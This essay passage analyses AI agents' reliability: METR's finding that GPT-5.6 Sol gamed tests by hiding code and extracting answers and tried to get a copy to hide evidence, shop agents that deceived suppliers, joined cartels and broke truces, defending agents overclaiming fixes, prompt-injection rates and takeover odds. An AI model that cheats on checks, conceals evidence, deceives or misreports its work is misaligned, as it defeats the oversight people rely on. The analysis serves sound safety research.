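A test is useful for training only if passing it requires doing the work. Reward hacking is getting the reward in a way the designers didn't intend, such as writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. METR encountered a severe case in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR (2026) detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

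| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest figure may be too low, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. The highest mostly measures how well the model finds shortcuts. The middle figure is based on very little data, because excluding the cheating removes all results for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research.

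This may be partly reassuring, because a system that fakes its results is less capable than it seems, and faking works only where somebody has built a flawed test. For example, an agent that pretends to have designed a pathogen still lacks a working one. The aims of an agent that fakes results may also be narrow, like those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

But those agents broke into a real company because of a test score. Finding a hidden answer file in a test environment also takes some of the same skills as finding a password on someone else's network, so a system that cheats this way shows a dangerous capability even though it fails the task. Counting cheating as failure can therefore make assessments of cyber risk misleading.

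Training a model not to cheat could also make its cheating harder to detect. If a model cheats ten times, and the developer punishes the eight cases it catches but unknowingly rewards the other two, the training reinforces the methods that escaped notice. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. A future model that misbehaved much less could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

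METR's reassurance looked weaker within weeks, when OpenAI's monitoring took 11 days to flag the agents that had reached the internet. On balance, gaming the measure makes a system less useful for honest work and more dangerous to leave unsupervised. This is especially worrying in safety research, where a faked result might not be discovered until people had relied on it.

### Ideas that take a century to prove themselves

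Some work cannot be tested well until much later, even in principle. Patel notes in the introduction to the interview *Terence Tao* that it can take decades or even millennia to confirm a correct idea. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, gives the example of Copernicus's theory that the planets go round the sun. At first it predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's theory that they go round the earth, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. A system rewarded for accurate predictions would have rejected Copernicus's theory in favor of Ptolemy's.

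Tao told Patel that an idea's value depends partly on what later scientists do with it, so models may never be able to learn to recognise a fruitful idea by reinforcement. He also found AI tools bad at making partial progress, because they tended to solve a problem outright or fail. He was speaking before OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, and he expected better models to solve more problems, but solutions to famous problems can be checked.

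Sanderson's example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. In the 1770s Lagrange suspected that symmetry was the key to a famous problem about equations, but he didn't solve it. About 60 years later Évariste Galois developed the idea, but the French academy rejected his papers, partly because they were hard to follow. Mathematicians took around a century to agree on the idea's value, and physicists found important uses for it even later. Patel had called this a hundred-year verification loop, but also warned that people often find a deep reason why AI can't do something shortly before AI does it.

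People also made these discoveries without a quick reward. Galois had learned mathematics on problems with definite answers, and his judgment somehow extended beyond them. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that models already extend their skills in this way to a substantial degree. He said early language models handled unfamiliar text badly until companies trained them on a wide range of writing, and he expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern as companies add more kinds of task. Amodei put the chance of AI matching "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His doubts about the technology concerned tasks such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

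Amodei runs a company that sells these models, and in that exchange he gave no measurements of how far the skills carry over. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the blogger thezvi suggests that more work is checkable than it seems if one counts the parts of a task and the ways of combining them. For example, engineers can test a Mars rocket's engines, software and air supply separately, long before anyone flies it.

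This argument holds for the parts of a project, but many projects fail when the parts are combined. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thrust in imperial units and another team's expected metric ones. A better test would have caught the mistake if someone had thought to run it. It is much harder to know in advance which combinations to test in a new institution or a political campaign.

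### Quick feedback and single attempts in dangerous work

Dangerous projects include both work that can be checked quickly and work that cannot. The table gives a rough judgment of how soon an agent would learn whether each step had succeeded, and how often it could attempt that step.

| Project | Step | When the result is clear | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Find a flaw in a copy of the software | Seconds to hours | Almost unlimited |
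| | Break into the real network | Minutes to days | Several, until someone notices |
| | Stay hidden for months | Unclear until discovery | One per target |
| | Keep a vital service down | Hours to weeks | Perhaps one |
| AI research | Make training code faster | Minutes | Almost unlimited |
| | Test a method on small models | Hours to days | Many |
| | Train a leading model | Months | A few a year |
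| | Confirm that a successor has the intended goals | Possibly never | Unclear |
| Bid for power | Persuade one person in conversation | Minutes | Many |
| | Recruit helpers for a secret plan | Weeks to months | Few, since any refusal may expose it |
| | Seize control and keep it | Days to years | Usually one |

Most steps in AI research suit agents well, which supports the indirect version of the argument. The last step, showing that a system is safe, is an exception because the evidence is ambiguous and slow to gather, while faster code and better benchmark scores are easy to reward. Automated research could therefore speed up capabilities much more than the work of making them safe.

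A cyberattack begins with the steps that agents can practise best, and a bid for power ends with those they can practise least. Repeated attempts help enormously when failures are private. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time:

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

The picture changes if a failure can end the whole project. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt leads to discovery. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability:

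p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or is discovered, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p). Its overall chance of success is 69% if each failure has a 5% chance of being discovered (d), and 18% if that chance is 50%. If every failure leads to discovery, the overall chance is only 10%. Most of the protection in this example comes from noticing failed attempts, so people can improve their odds without making the agent less skilled.

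A task that allows only one attempt can still succeed, especially if it can be rehearsed. Apollo 11 landed on the moon at the first try, after years of work in simulators and a rehearsal in which Apollo 10 flew to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The engineers could rehearse because they understood gravity and rocket engines very well. An agent could practise an attack on a copy of a control system if it obtained accurate details. A simulated coup is a much poorer rehearsal, because whether the simulated officers obey depends on the designer's guesses about real ones.

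Developers may face the same difficulty when they set an AI system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can learn from their mistakes with weak AI systems, but will have only one chance to give the right goals to the first system capable of taking over.

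## Do agents' skills hold up against opponents who adapt?

Most tasks used to test agents stay the same while the agent works on them. A software bug doesn't change when someone tries to fix it, but a security team that notices an intruder resets the passwords, and a trader who spots a rival's weakness keeps exploiting it.

An agent's average success rate is a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent who is looking for its worst case. Suppose an agent handles 99 kinds of situation perfectly and always fails at one other. If situations arrive at random, it succeeds 99% of the time. But an opponent who can choose the situation and tries each kind in turn will find the bad one after about 50 attempts on average, and can then win every time.

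### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go give the clearest example. One of the strongest, KataGo, learned by self-play, practising against itself until it was far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo. It had access to KataGo's response to any position, but not to its internal workings.

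The attacker first learned to get KataGo to end games too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and repeated the training, and the attacker found another. It got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the whole ring. The attacker won more than 97% of games this way against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it had trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Human experts have since learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

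Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was a change KataGo's developer had already made, which added ring positions to the program's practice games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new Go program on a different type of neural network. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. Programs play better when they search more positions per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

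| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same nine rounds, against that separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
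| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, and so did more search. In one example from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same work, more search cut an attacker's win rate from 65% to 27%. But none of the three defences withstood every new attacker. The version that practised on ring positions never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training that attacker beat it in 92% of games.

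Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A novice who has had the idea explained can defend against all of them, but the programs seemed to learn each variation separately. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are N possible attacks, and a defender finds them by random sampling and repairs them one at a time. The expected number of samples it needs is:

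N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

If an attacker chooses at random among 1,000 equally likely attacks, and the defender fixes the flaw behind each attack after first seeing it, the defender must see about 7,500 attempts on average before every attack is blocked. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair stops a whole family, the average is about 29.

KataGo has changed since 2024, so these win rates may not apply to the current version. No defence published since then appears to have withstood newly trained attackers.

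The Go attackers had a big advantage because they could practise in private on a frozen copy of their opponent. An AI agent can do the same with a widely used program, but not with a government. The agent's developer, however, can run as many practice games as it likes against the agent.

### Do planted instructions still work on agents?

Language-model agents have a well-known weakness of their own. An attacker can plant an instruction in a web page, email or file that an agent reads while it works. If the agent treats the instruction as an order from its user, the attacker has hijacked it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

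In an early public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded against all 50 agents tested (Zou, *Current State of AI Agent Security*). In a later competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and at least some succeeded against each of the 13 models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

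The best models have improved a lot since then. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces figures from July for how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
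| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The tests may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a drop as large as 33.6% to 2.0%. OpenAI's models improved much less between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks that came directly through the chat but did worse against those that came through tools and outside content, where an agent would meet most of them.

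Anthropic published the July figures, which cover its own models and its rivals', so it had an interest in the result. The figures are hard to check against the rivals' own publications. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had released results for four kinds of agent work with Opus 4.8, while OpenAI had released results for one kind with GPT-5.5 and Google had released none.

Repeated attempts help an attacker, though less than one might expect. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 38% of cases:

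1 − 0.969^15 = 0.38

The measured figure was 20%. Some situations probably resist nearly everything an attacker tries, while others give way quickly.

A long run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Willison (2026) describes 6,000 attempts that all failed. If those were a random sample of all future attempts, we could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,000 would succeed. But serious attackers don't choose their methods at random, and Willison points out that a more sophisticated attack might still get through. He still advises against using agents where a planted instruction could do irreversible damage. Schneier thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

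### Agents that run a shop

Shopkeepers face milder opponents, such as customers who want a discount and suppliers who overcharge. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions to make a profit, which included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

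Anthropic's AI store lost money in its first phase. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their price. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent software for keeping track of customers, and opened more machines, including in New York and London. Anthropic says that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. It changed the models and the tools over the same period, so we can't tell which reduced the losses.

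People could still manipulate the more profitable agent. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version of it in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation. The reporters were doing this for fun, and a shopkeeper so easily persuaded would not last long against professional fraudsters.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, which makes models easier to compare. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The score is the average of five runs. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete with one another.

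Newer models have not done steadily better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deception and sought power to make more money. Opus 4.8 behaved better, although it still joined price-fixing cartels. But it did worse in both the ordinary and competitive versions of the benchmark, apparently partly because it was weak against adversarial agents. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model as a step back towards the earlier behaviour.

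Claude Opus 5 then competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

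Ruthlessness therefore wasn't enough to beat the other agents. But the simulation is a weak test of how an agent handles retaliation, because cheated customers can't sue. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. A real company that ignored them would lose customers, and a regulator might intervene.

### When the same models attack and defend

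AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and few published cyber tests include any. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 23 matches in which two teams of AI agents attacked each other's systems while protecting their own. Twelve were draws, and in the most common result neither team captured anything. Agents were better at finding and patching flaws than at breaking in. That advantage no longer held when a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service running and stopped the attack completely.

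*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on exploiting and repairing the same flaws. Of 209 publicly known flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. An older OpenAI model repaired slightly more than it exploited, though that difference could be chance. On software with flaws that weren't public, agents scored higher at repair than at attack in two cases and higher at attack in three.

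Heldt and colleagues then had the two sides take turns, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing both. The attacker could read each repair before responding, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. It also won whenever a repair broke the program, so some of those wins may not have required getting past a working repair. Many rounds also came from the same sessions, so they aren't 117 separate tests. A better measure of how often repairs were incomplete comes from checks made after the original attack had stopped working. At least one other attack succeeded in 92 of those 524 checks, or about 18%.

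The defending agents were also overconfident. They claimed to have completed the repair in 12 cases with known scores on nonpublic software, but the repair fell short in nine.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) reports a much more encouraging result. Models wrote defences for a chatbot that guards a password, and within ten rounds none of the attackers in the test could get the password out. But the attackers came from an earlier part of the experiment and did not adapt to the new defences. The Go studies found that defending against a fixed attack is easier than defending against attackers who adapt.

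*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) pitted agents against each other over the controls of a humanoid robot, and defenders did worse against attackers that kept changing. Without a defender, attacks disrupted 30 of 40 missions. When a defending agent faced those disruptive attacks, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 tests.

Real defenders have advantages that most of these tests leave out. They can search their own systems before anyone attacks, with full access and as much time as they want. In the August 2025 final of a US government competition, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. It used a staging copy, so a bad repair couldn't interrupt anyone's work.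 The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a similar pilot and warns that artificial tests give a limited picture of real use.

UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests that AI can also help defenders detect intrusions and respond to them automatically. Britain plans to use AI agents for cyber defence, though the plan is not evidence that they work. CPO Magazine's *“Cyber Shield,” Britain’s Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project* describes "red" agents that would look for weaknesses in the country's own systems and "blue" agents that would fight off attacks.

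A repair also protects only the people who install it. The WannaCry malware spread around the world in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Even if AI could find and repair such flaws in hours, a hospital would remain exposed until somebody had time to restart its machines.

### Taking power as a contest

A skeptic can use this evidence to argue that taking power is much harder than any test of skill. An agent that tried would face governments, armies, banks and technology companies, which would see at least some of what it did and respond. They could freeze its accounts, arrest its helpers, disconnect networks, switch off data centres and use their own AI systems against it. NCC Group, a security firm, thinks defenders have several fundamental advantages even in ordinary cybersecurity. A government has many more because it can also use force.

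I think the best version of this argument is that the agent's role changes halfway through. It needs to find only one weak point to break into a network, but once it has taken control, it has to defend every data centre, power line and helper it relies on against opponents who can attack any of them. In Heldt and colleagues' experiment, agents defended very badly. The opponents might also have a copy of the model to practise on, as the Go attackers did, and a trick that an amateur could use might be enough to beat the agent.

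Someone worried about takeover could reply that self-play has already produced superhuman skill in contests. The evidence comes almost entirely from closed games, and KataGo shows that self-play can leave a serious weakness even in those. Besides Go, AI systems have beaten professionals at poker and the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2022 Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. Diplomacy is closer to politics than Go is, but it still has a fixed map, known rules and a clear winner. Meta also had to use records of human games, because a system that practises only with itself can develop habits that make no sense to people.

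An agent could also run many copies, so that only one of them had to succeed. Suppose that each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.5% chance:

1 − 0.995^1000 = 0.99

But copies of one model are far from independent. If the same countermeasure stops all of them, the chance stays at 0.5%. The ring trick worked on several different Go programs, and Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks on one agent also work on other models, so a countermeasure that works on one copy would probably work on nearly all the others. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that many copies can attempt a lot in a real network, but the company wasn't expecting them.

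The reply with the best evidence from open-ended settings is that defenders may be slow. Even OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing in July. In 2020, hackers spent months inside several American government departments after tampering with software from the company SolarWinds, and the government later linked them to Russian intelligence. A private security firm noticed the intrusion first, because the hackers had broken into it too.

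Defenders may also depend on the system they would need to switch off. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Most customers kept the product because going without protection seemed worse. A government that used AI agents to defend its networks would face a harder choice if it began to suspect the agents, particularly if the attacker was another copy of the same model.

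In all these real cases, people eventually noticed the problem and regained control, so defenders' slowness is more useful for a surprise attack than for a lasting takeover.
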